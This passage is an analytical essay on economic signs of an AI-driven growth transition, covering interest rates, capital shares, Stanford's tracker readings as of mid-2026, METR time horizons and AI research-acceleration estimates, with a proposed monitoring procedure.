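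The tests are more convincing than the dates. Nordhaus extended past trends in a straight line, although his own model describes a process that speeds up. Past estimates of the elasticity may also be weak evidence about future machines. In 1700, for example, no amount of data on fuel prices would have shown that coal would later replace horses.

The ratio of capital to output is an ambiguous sign because an AI-driven transition could raise or lower it. Suppose an economy has capital worth 300 and produces 100 a year, a ratio of 3. If firms build data centres worth 30 that do not yet produce anything, the ratio rises to 3.3. If this capital, now worth 330, later produces 165 a year because AI runs it with few workers, the ratio falls to 2. Nordhaus expected a rise partly because he adjusted capital for quality. In his equations, output eventually becomes proportional to this quality-adjusted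 capital, so the unadjusted ratio would fall as machines improve. An observer could not tell from a falling ratio whether a boom was failing or succeeding.

### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Stanford's additions include the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. Chow and colleagues argue that it should rise well before output does. Someone who earns $50,000 and expects to earn $500,000 in ten years has little reason to save and may want to borrow. If most people expect to become much richer, savings become scarce and borrowers must offer higher rates. People who expect AI to cause human extinction have no reason to save either, so that belief also pushes rates up.

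The simplest version of the argument is the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/θ

where r is the real interest rate, g is expected growth in consumption per person, and ρ measures how much people discount the future, including the risk that they won't be alive. θ measures how readily people move spending from one year to another when interest rates change. If ρ is 1 percent and θ is 1, growth of 1 percent gives a rate of 2 percent, while growth of 30 percent gives a rate of 31 percent. Economists usually set θ between 0.2 and 2. Even at 2, growth of 30 percent would imply a rate of 16 percent, far outside modern experience.

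Smaller increases in expected growth are much harder to detect in interest rates. Using data from up to 89 countries, Chow and colleagues found that an extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with real interest rates 0.2 to 0.65 points higher. Growth expectations explained between 1 and 27 percent of the variation in rates. On these estimates, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 5 percent would add between 0.6 and 2 points to real rates. Halperin says in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that long-term rates had already risen by 3 or 4 points since the depths of the pandemic, probably because central banks were fighting inflation. He thinks interest rates are useful for checking whether investors expect 30 percent growth within the next few decades, but that 5 percent growth would be hard to detect.

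Heavy borrowing to build data centres also raises interest rates. It reflects the borrowers' hopes, and would push rates up for a while even if those hopes proved wrong. An ageing population and changes in the risk of government default can also move rates.

A more serious objection is that good news about AI may lower rates. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined American government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading companies released AI models. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. In the simplest model, this would mean that investors had come to expect less growth or thought an extreme outcome less likely.

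Several other explanations would allow expected growth to rise while yields fall:

- AI could enrich people who own shares while leaving the people who buy safe bonds worse off. The economist Caleb Maresca models this kind of inequality in a paper quoted in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, yet the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero.
- Wealthy households save more of their income, so if AI's gains go mainly to them, demand for safe assets could rise.
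- Faster growth could improve the government's finances and make its debt safer.
- People save more when the future is uncertain. This effect would have to be very large, though. In the version of the Ramsey rule that includes uncertainty, with θ at 1, cancelling three extra points of growth takes a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points a year.

The Ramsey rule also assumes that people value extra spending less as they get richer. If AI brings new goods that people badly want, or if people care mostly about their income relative to others', expected growth may have little effect on interest rates.

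Real rates of 15 percent would still be strong evidence that investors expected something extraordinary, but would not show whether they expected prosperity or extinction. Normal rates are much weaker evidence that nothing extraordinary is coming, because they reflect what investors believe, and investors can be wrong. If lenders in 1780 shared Adam Smith's views, bond prices would have given no warning of the Industrial Revolution.

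Share prices are even harder to interpret. Chow and colleagues note that a company's shares would be worthless if humans went extinct, that a government might take over a very successful AI company, and that such a company might not be listed on a stock exchange. Faster growth also raises the interest rate that investors use to value future profits, so it can lower share prices even when profits rise.

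### How much human labour AI still needs

A company with almost no employees can still depend heavily on its suppliers' workers. Stanford therefore tracks the network-adjusted capital share, which is the share of each dollar spent on a product that goes to capital rather than labour across the whole supply chain.

Suppose an AI service pays 30 percent of its revenue to the owners of its own capital, 20 percent to its workers, 35 percent for chips and 15 percent for power. If the network-adjusted share is 0.6 for chips and 0.8 for power, the share for the service is

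0.30 + (0.35 × 0.6) + (0.15 × 0.8) = 0.63

Labour receives the other 37 cents of each dollar: 20 in the service itself, 14 through chips and 3 through power. If the service replaced all its own workers with machines at the same cost, the share not going to labour would rise to 0.83. Any further increase would have to come from the service's suppliers.

A share of 1 would mean that machines could produce the service, and everything needed to make it, without human labour. At that point, growth would depend on how quickly the machines could reproduce themselves. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses American data on what each industry buys from the others to estimate this speed, and finds that a fully automated economy could double in about a year with current production methods. This estimate is an upper limit, and it doesn't show how close the economy is to full automation.

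Stanford publishes the share for electronics manufacturing and the highest share in any sector. An estimate for AI services would be more useful. Fast growth in AI revenue, which many people measure, can't free an economy from labour if every new data centre needs as many engineers, builders and electricians as the last one. Researchers can also measure labour's part without forecasting what AI will be able to do. They could study chip design, chip manufacturing, construction and electricity separately, then combine the results and repeat the process each year.

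High profits could distort the measure. If a shortage doubled the price of chips in the example and the chipmaker kept all the extra money, labour would still receive 37 cents, but out of $1.35 instead of $1. The service's share would rise from 0.63 to 0.73 without any new automation. Researchers should also count the hours of work behind each unit of computing, which don't change with the chipmaker's profit margin.

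### Early signs and direct signs

In the Federal Reserve staff note *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) expect the first signs to be better and cheaper AI, followed by investment and adoption by firms, and finally by changes in national productivity and employment. The White House chapter similarly treats total factor productivity as a lagging sign and notes that many of the productivity gains of the 1990s came from technology that firms bought in the 1970s and 1980s.

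The earliest signs are the most loosely connected to growth. A system may complete a long task in a test but still be too expensive or unreliable for a firm to use. Investment can also be misleading. The Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes a model in which AI companies' spending plans make sense if average growth is about to rise from 2 to 7 percent. Spending on that scale is evidence of what those companies expect, but they could all be making the same mistake.

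Automation of AI research is probably the most important early sign, because it could speed up all the later ones. It should be measured by results, such as how much faster a laboratory improves its models with the same computing power. The amount of code AI writes would rise even if human judgement or a shortage of computing power still limited the pace of research.

Output and productivity are direct evidence, and Stanford prefers such measures to what it calls "more leading, speculative indicators". But yearly noise can hide a modest rise in growth for many years, though not a very large one. Direct measures are therefore adequate for detecting an explosion in growth, but they give little warning of one and are poor at detecting a gradual transition.

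Soto and colleagues suggest several signs between these extremes. One is a widening gap in productivity growth between industries that AI affects heavily, such as finance and information, and those it affects little, such as construction. The gap could widen before national productivity changes, although the two groups may have differed before AI. Another is a lasting change in employment among the most exposed workers, particularly in the hiring of young people.

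A good sign should have a clear direction, frequent data and a known record of false alarms. None of the main candidates does well on all three.

| Sign | Direction before a transition | New data | Record of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of tasks AI can complete | Up | With new models | Too short to judge |
| Cost of computing | Down | Often | Poor: fell for over 70 years without a transition |
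| Investment in data centres and computers | Up | Monthly or quarterly | Poor: computer investment also boomed in the 1990s |
| Share of firms using AI | Up | Every two weeks | Too short, and misses how much they use it |
| Real interest rates | Disputed | Daily | Poor for small rises |
| Capital's share of income | Up | Quarterly | Poor: housing and measurement errors can raise it |
| Network-adjusted capital share | Up | Depends on supply-chain data | Little studied, and profits can raise it |
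| Productivity gap between industries | Wider | Quarterly | Little studied |
| National output growth | Up | Quarterly | Good for very large rises only |

A forecaster who treated the falling cost of computing as sufficient evidence of an economic transition would have raised a false alarm for decades. Nordhaus found that the cost fell by 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014, while American productivity growth peaked in the 1950s and then slowed.

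Stanford controls false alarms by comparing each indicator with a simulated range based on its behaviour up to 2019. It counts values from the 80th to the 95th percentile as mild evidence of a transition and anything higher as strong evidence. If nothing had changed and the simulations were accurate, an average of 2.4 of the 12 indicators would still count as mild or strong evidence. These false alarms could easily appear together because several of the indicators overlap.

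The method also makes long trends look newer than they are. Stanford centres the simulated range on each indicator's level in 2010 so that the persistence of a trend counts as evidence. A share that has risen steadily for decades can therefore qualify as strong evidence even if its rise has not sped up. It would help to report separately whether each indicator has departed from its earlier trend.

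### If AI spreads slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will resemble earlier technologies, with transformative effects that unfold "over decades". A summary published by O'Reilly compares AI with electricity, cars and the internet, where the pace of change depended more on adoption than on invention. Even as the technology improved, firms still had to build infrastructure, reorganise work and train people.

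The long delay before steam affected British growth supports those who expect AI to be adopted slowly. But even with slow adoption, the transition could be quick by historical standards. By Hanson's figures, a transition that took four decades would be about ten times as fast as the industrial one. *Lab vs. Life* points out that before ChatGPT, most people would have considered decades quite fast.

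Nordhaus gives a reason to think AI might eventually break the pattern. Earlier machines multiplied what a worker could do, whereas sufficiently capable AI would replace the worker's intelligence. Reducing an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but removing the last pilot ends the dependence on pilots. Similarly, if people still have to do a fifth of the work in a job, automating the rest can raise output per worker at most fivefold, and the limit rises to a hundredfold if they have to do only a hundredth. One would therefore expect modest productivity gains for a long time, whether or not AI eventually breaks the pattern.

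Rising AI capability and heavy investment are both compatible with slow adoption, so they can't settle the disagreement either. A better test is how long it takes, once AI can do a job reliably at a competitive cost, for most firms in that trade to depend on it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, this delay should remain long even as AI improves, and people should move into new tasks that keep labour's share of income fairly stable. If they are wrong, the delay should shrink with each generation of AI, as the systems do more of the work of fitting themselves into firms. Surveys would need to record how much of each job AI does, because counting adopters alone doesn't distinguish a firm that uses AI once a fortnight to draft emails from one that has automated its accounts.

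## Reading the signs in late 2026

By late 2026, AI systems could complete much longer tasks than they could a year earlier and were doing a growing share of the work inside leading AI companies. Investment in data centres had risen sharply. But growth in American output and productivity was still close to its historical average in July, when Stanford last published readings. One would expect this pattern early in a transition, but also in a boom that changes little.

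### How Stanford classifies its indicators

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sorts the 12 indicators in its Transformation Tracker into contradictory, neutral, mild or strong evidence of an economic transformation. It treats each indicator separately, in five steps:

1. Put the indicator on a scale where a rise points towards a transformation. For a share s, Stanford uses the logit, ln(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper or lower limit. A capital share of 40 percent becomes −0.41, and one of 90 percent becomes 2.20.
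2. Fit a straight line to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and estimate how long deviations from the line tend to last.
3. Simulate many alternative histories from this fit and refit the line to each one, to allow for errors in the original line.
4. Simulate values after 2019 from each refitted line, holding the line flat at its 2010 level.
5. Compare the latest one-year average with the simulated averages. A value at or below the 20th percentile is contradictory evidence, one from the 80th up to the 95th is mild, and one at the 95th or above is strong. Anything else is neutral.

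Stanford describes its updates as monthly, but the latest available readings are from 1 July 2026.

| Evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, labour productivity, total factor productivity and energy use; network-adjusted capital share for electronics; highest network-adjusted capital share in any sector |
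| Contradictory | None |

Stanford sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

### How many readings could be false alarms

If nothing had changed and the 12 indicators were independent, chance would produce an average of 0.6 strong readings (5 percent of 12), 1.8 mild, 7.2 neutral and 2.4 contradictory. The actual readings are two strong, four mild, six neutral and none contradictory. The probability of getting six or more mild or strong readings by chance would be only about 2 percent, which looks like good evidence that something has changed.

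However, the indicators overlap. Three measure growth in output or productivity, three measure capital's share of income, three measure computing and software, and two measure energy. All three computing and software indicators are mild or strong, so a single shift in what firms invest in could explain three of the six mild or strong readings. If the 12 indicators behaved like four independent groups of three identical series, the chance that at least half would be mild or strong would be 18 percent, compared with 2 percent if all 12 were independent.

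The treatment of trends matters even more. Suppose a share has risen by half a percentage point a year since 1997, with random deviations of about 3 points around its trend. The 95th percentile is then roughly 5 points above the 2010 level, and the share passes it around 2020 just by continuing to rise at the same rate. By 2026 the share is 8 points above the 2010 level, and Stanford would call this strong evidence even though the trend has not changed.

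Both strong readings continue historical upward trends, according to Stanford's own notes. Of the other ten indicators, four are mild and none is strong. Ten independent series would produce at least four mild or strong readings by chance about 12 percent of the time, and overlapping series would do so more often. One of the mild readings is also weaker evidence than it seems, because information-processing equipment has only regained the share it had in the early 2000s, and no transition followed then.

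The tracker is therefore only slight evidence that a transition has begun. It is better evidence that explosive growth had not begun by mid-2026, because output and productivity would have had to rise sharply.

### Investment, energy and jobs

Federal Reserve economists reached a similar view of the national data in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), having completed most of their analysis in June. They found that investment had risen steeply in data centre buildings and in the chips and other equipment inside them. AI companies already accounted for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. But most firms were using AI lightly or not at all, and its effect on national productivity appeared small. The economists attribute a recent pickup in productivity growth mostly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI.

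They also found that the prices of memory chips and other data-centre supplies had risen, so investment figures in dollars overstate the physical expansion. If spending on chips rose by 50 percent and their price by 20 percent, firms would have bought only 25 percent more chips.

The reading for electricity is mild because generation is growing only slightly faster than before. Rapid growth in data centres has a small effect on national totals. If data centres use 4 percent of a country's electricity and their use grows by 20 percent a year, they add only 0.8 percentage points to the growth of the total. Before the Industrial Revolution, coal's share of energy was a better guide than the growth of coal use, and data centres' share of electricity would probably be a better guide now. Real interest rates were high in July but still within their normal range, and small rises have several possible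 explanations besides AI.

It is not even clear whether workers are using AI more. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* compares several surveys of American workers. Hartley and colleagues report a fall in the use of generative AI at work, while Gallup and another research team report continued growth towards 50 percent. American firms expect to use AI only slightly more than they do now, whereas firms in Britain, Germany and Australia expect an increase.

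The clearest change in employment is among young workers. Stanford researchers used payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen since ChatGPT's release in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI, and had grown in the other three. The pattern weakens with age and disappears among older workers. In August, Stanford announced a revised version of Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026) with a headline that put the employment gap for young workers at 19 percent but reported no widespread displacement.

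Employment fell or grew more slowly in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, but had no clear relationship with the use of AI to assist workers. This makes AI a more likely cause of the cutbacks in young staff, though employers might have made them for unrelated reasons. Either way, the effect on total employment is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7 percent of the sample at the start, so even if the 19 percent gap applied to all of them, it would amount to 1.3 percent of employment.

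### Longer tasks, if the answers are easy to check

AI capability has changed much faster than the economy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by time horizon. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's estimate of the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

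The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, an error of that size would move the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about four months. The reanalysis could not test whether METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which would be a more serious problem because it would bias the doubling time too.

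Data on how long people take to complete long tasks are also scarce. As of January, METR (2026) had measured this time for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its collection that take people eight hours or more, and had estimated it for the rest.

The same multiple of task length can also be a larger or smaller step in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes early progress look faster than it was, but it should affect the recent trend less, because the best models are now well past 30 minutes.

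The main limitation is the type of task. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers automatically in those fields, which makes it easier to train models by trial and error. METR's November update included some tasks that require more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the best had improved at designing tests, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

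### How much AI research AI can do

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results.

| Time a person would need | Completed unaided in March 2026 | Completed unaided in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
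| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. On these figures, the length of the tasks they could complete at a given success rate at least doubled in seven months. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave agents, so better agents may not explain all of the rise.

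OpenAI's agents have a much shorter time horizon on the company's own work than on METR's tests. They succeed on 46 percent of tasks of two to four hours, so they would reach 50 percent at somewhat under three hours, less than a tenth of a 40-hour working week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and technologist Ramez Naam (2026) finds an even larger gap at the stricter standard of 80 percent success. He compares company data with estimates of METR's horizon for the same models. The estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as on Google's.

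Part of the difference may come from tasks that nobody could complete as assigned. If a tenth of real requests are impossible, an agent needs to succeed at 89 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. But such tasks probably can't explain a factor of 33. Unreliability is an obstacle for anyone who wants to leave an agent to work alone.

Agents also seem to play little part in deciding what to research. In an earlier report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote. This measure may understate the agents' role because a plan takes fewer words than a program, but people still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

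The best evidence that AI is nevertheless speeding up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI and observed no bottleneck that would stop it from increasing.

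Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also acknowledges that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate relies partly on an index of many benchmarks, so it could overstate general progress if models have improved most where answers are easy to check. A speed-up seems likely, but its size is very uncertain.

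### Why some forecasts became shorter

METR's assessment was the largest single reason the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, changed its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, the member of the group who expected the fastest progress had given an even chance that AI able to replace the best researchers would arrive before 2029.

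They began with METR's estimate that progress had doubled in speed and its guess that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, this gives

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. With METR's full range of 1.3 to 3, the same calculation gives anything from 1.2 to 2.4.

The group then used several methods to estimate what would follow. Extending recent progress in a straight line gives dates from July to the end of 2027, while extending what staff report about their own productivity gives mid-2028. The group's main model, restricted to simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up, gives February 2027. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the model gave later dates. These methods use much of the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears.

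Before the assessment, even the group's most aggressive model had given a speed-up this large by November less than a 4 percent chance. Such a surprise could mean that the model was wrong, that METR's estimate was too high, or both. Suppose METR would report a speed-up of this size 90 percent of the time if it were real and 10 percent of the time if it were not. Its report would then raise the chance that the speed-up was real from 4 percent to 27 percent. The forecasters also had other evidence and reasons to doubt their model, so they could reasonably have ended up higher. But restricting the model to simulations that match the estimate treats an uncertain and partly secret figure as correct.

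### Comparison with the industrial transition

The signs have changed in roughly the same order as they did before England industrialized, when some techniques improved decades before national output began to grow faster.

| Family | Before or during industrialisation | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Watch prices fell at least 50 years before 1760 | Rapid gains, mostly where answers are easy to check |
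| Energy | Coal's share rose for two centuries before 1760 | Slightly faster growth in electricity generation |
| Population | Ordinary growth until after 1800 | At OpenAI, agents worked 3.1 days for each human workday by mid-August |
| Institutions | Political settlement of 1688, with doubtful effects | Faster data-centre permits, with effects hard to separate from demand |
| Inequality | Rose during industrialisation | Capital's share continued an older rise |

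This resemblance is weak evidence of a coming transition, because the falling cost of computing produced much the same pattern for decades without one. The figure for agents is also a poor measure of population, because a day of an agent's work is not worth the same as a day of a researcher's.

Flat productivity doesn't rule out a transition either, since steam power had almost no effect on growth for decades while it accounted for a tiny share of national income. The delay could be shorter for AI because its use can grow much faster. If the use of an input doubles every year, it adds about 0.1 percentage points to growth once it accounts for 0.15 percent of national income. If its share of income also doubles every year, its contribution passes one percentage point just over three years later. Few inputs sustain such growth for long, but if AI did, growth in the national statistics could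 rise quickly after a period of little change.

People who disagree about AI's future explain the gap between capability and output differently. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to transform research inside a few companies before it transforms the economy, so they give little weight to national productivity. Naam thinks the gap shows that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. The technology investor Stephen Messer blames firms, arguing in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* (2026) that productivity won't rise until companies stop using AI mainly to cut costs and start building with it. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who regards AI as a normal technology, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

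The disagreement between Lifland and Naam depends largely on whether the gap between agents' horizons on tests and on real work is constant. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap means real work lags the tests by only about 18 months. Naam believes the gap is widening, because OpenAI's horizon at 80 percent success grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. But success rates for tasks completed unaided rose quickly between March and October, which seems to favour Lifland. The two results are compatible if agents are learning to do longer tasks sometimes but not reliably. A few more rounds of data on the same real tasks should therefore be more informative than another record on METR's tests.

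### A procedure for monitoring

Anyone monitoring for a transition should first write down which signs to follow, what readings would matter and how much each would change the forecast. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the sign's reliability score, which is how many times more often the sign appears before a transition than without one. Someone who gives a transition a 10 percent chance has odds of 1 to 9. A sign with a score of 3 changes them to 3 to 9, or 25 percent. A sign that is expected with or without a transition has a score near 1 and should barely change the forecast, however impressive it looks.

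The thresholds below are judgements, since no past AI-driven transition exists from which to estimate them.

| What to check | How often | Reading that should raise the forecast | Reading that should lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research tasks completed unaided | Quarterly | 80% success on a fixed set of 4- to 8-hour tasks | No improvement for a year while test scores rise |
| Devising training methods as good as recent human ones that the model has not seen | With each leading model | Most of the human gain on several methods | Little gain from several generations of models |
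| Research progress with the same computing power | Twice a year | Outsiders confirm a doubled pace at two or more companies | The speed-up disappears when computing power is held constant |
| Human hours per unit of new computing capacity | Yearly | Hours halve within two years | Hours stay level as capacity grows |
| Employment in exposed jobs | Quarterly | The gap spreads to workers over 30 | The gap closes while AI use grows |
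| Productivity in exposed and other industries | Quarterly | The gap widens beyond its earlier trend for two years | No change after most firms use AI heavily |
| National output and productivity | Quarterly | Both exceed Stanford's 95th percentile for a year | Both stay neutral for years after wide adoption |

Measuring the human hours needed per unit of computing would be especially valuable, but it would require regular surveys of chipmakers, builders and power companies. Signs in national data appear later but are harder to dismiss, so a monitor should use them to confirm a change that earlier signs have suggested.

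Checking more often than necessary creates more false alarms. If each check has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, 12 independent checks in a year have a 46 percent chance of producing at least one, compared with 19 percent for four checks. Stanford's monthly readings use one-year averages, so consecutive readings share most of their data. Their false alarms are fewer but can last for months, and a second strong reading a month after the first adds little evidence. A monitor should wait for data that don't overlap, or for confirmation from a different kind of sign.

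### Gaming, relabelling and revised data

A company that trains its models for a well-known test can raise their scores without making them much more useful. Scores on public tests would then rise while results on hidden tasks and real work stayed flat. Results on real work can also mislead, even unintentionally, when the mix of tasks changes. Suppose agents succeed at 80 percent of easy tasks and 20 percent of hard ones. If the share of easy tasks rises from half to four-fifths, overall success rises from 50 to 68 percent with no improvement in the agents. Monitors can detect this by giving each new model the same private set of old tasks.

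Some measures rise with effort or spending rather than with results. In its September report, OpenAI warned that the amount of code its teams produce is easy to count but hard to relate to research progress. Its researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power. A monitor should therefore ask for results per unit of computing power whenever a company reports more activity.

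Relabelling can make progress look larger or smaller without any change in the data. Stanford launched its tracker in June 2026 as the "Takeoff Tracker", and changing that name is harmless, but redefining a milestone would mislead readers. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, more than half of successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. This is compatible with the announcement because the definition allows for human direction, but someone who read only the milestone might expect much more independence. Monitors should record the definition alongside each milestone and, after any change, calculate both the old and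 new versions for at least a year.

Those monitoring the signs should save every release of the data, not just the latest series, so they can catch revisions. OpenAI, for instance, used an updated method to compare March with October, so its March figures should not be combined with those in older reports. If a reading changes category, they can rerun the test on the saved data to find out whether new observations or revised old ones caused the change. A change that comes only from revision may still be correct, but they should use it to redate the sign rather than count it as new evidence of acceleration.
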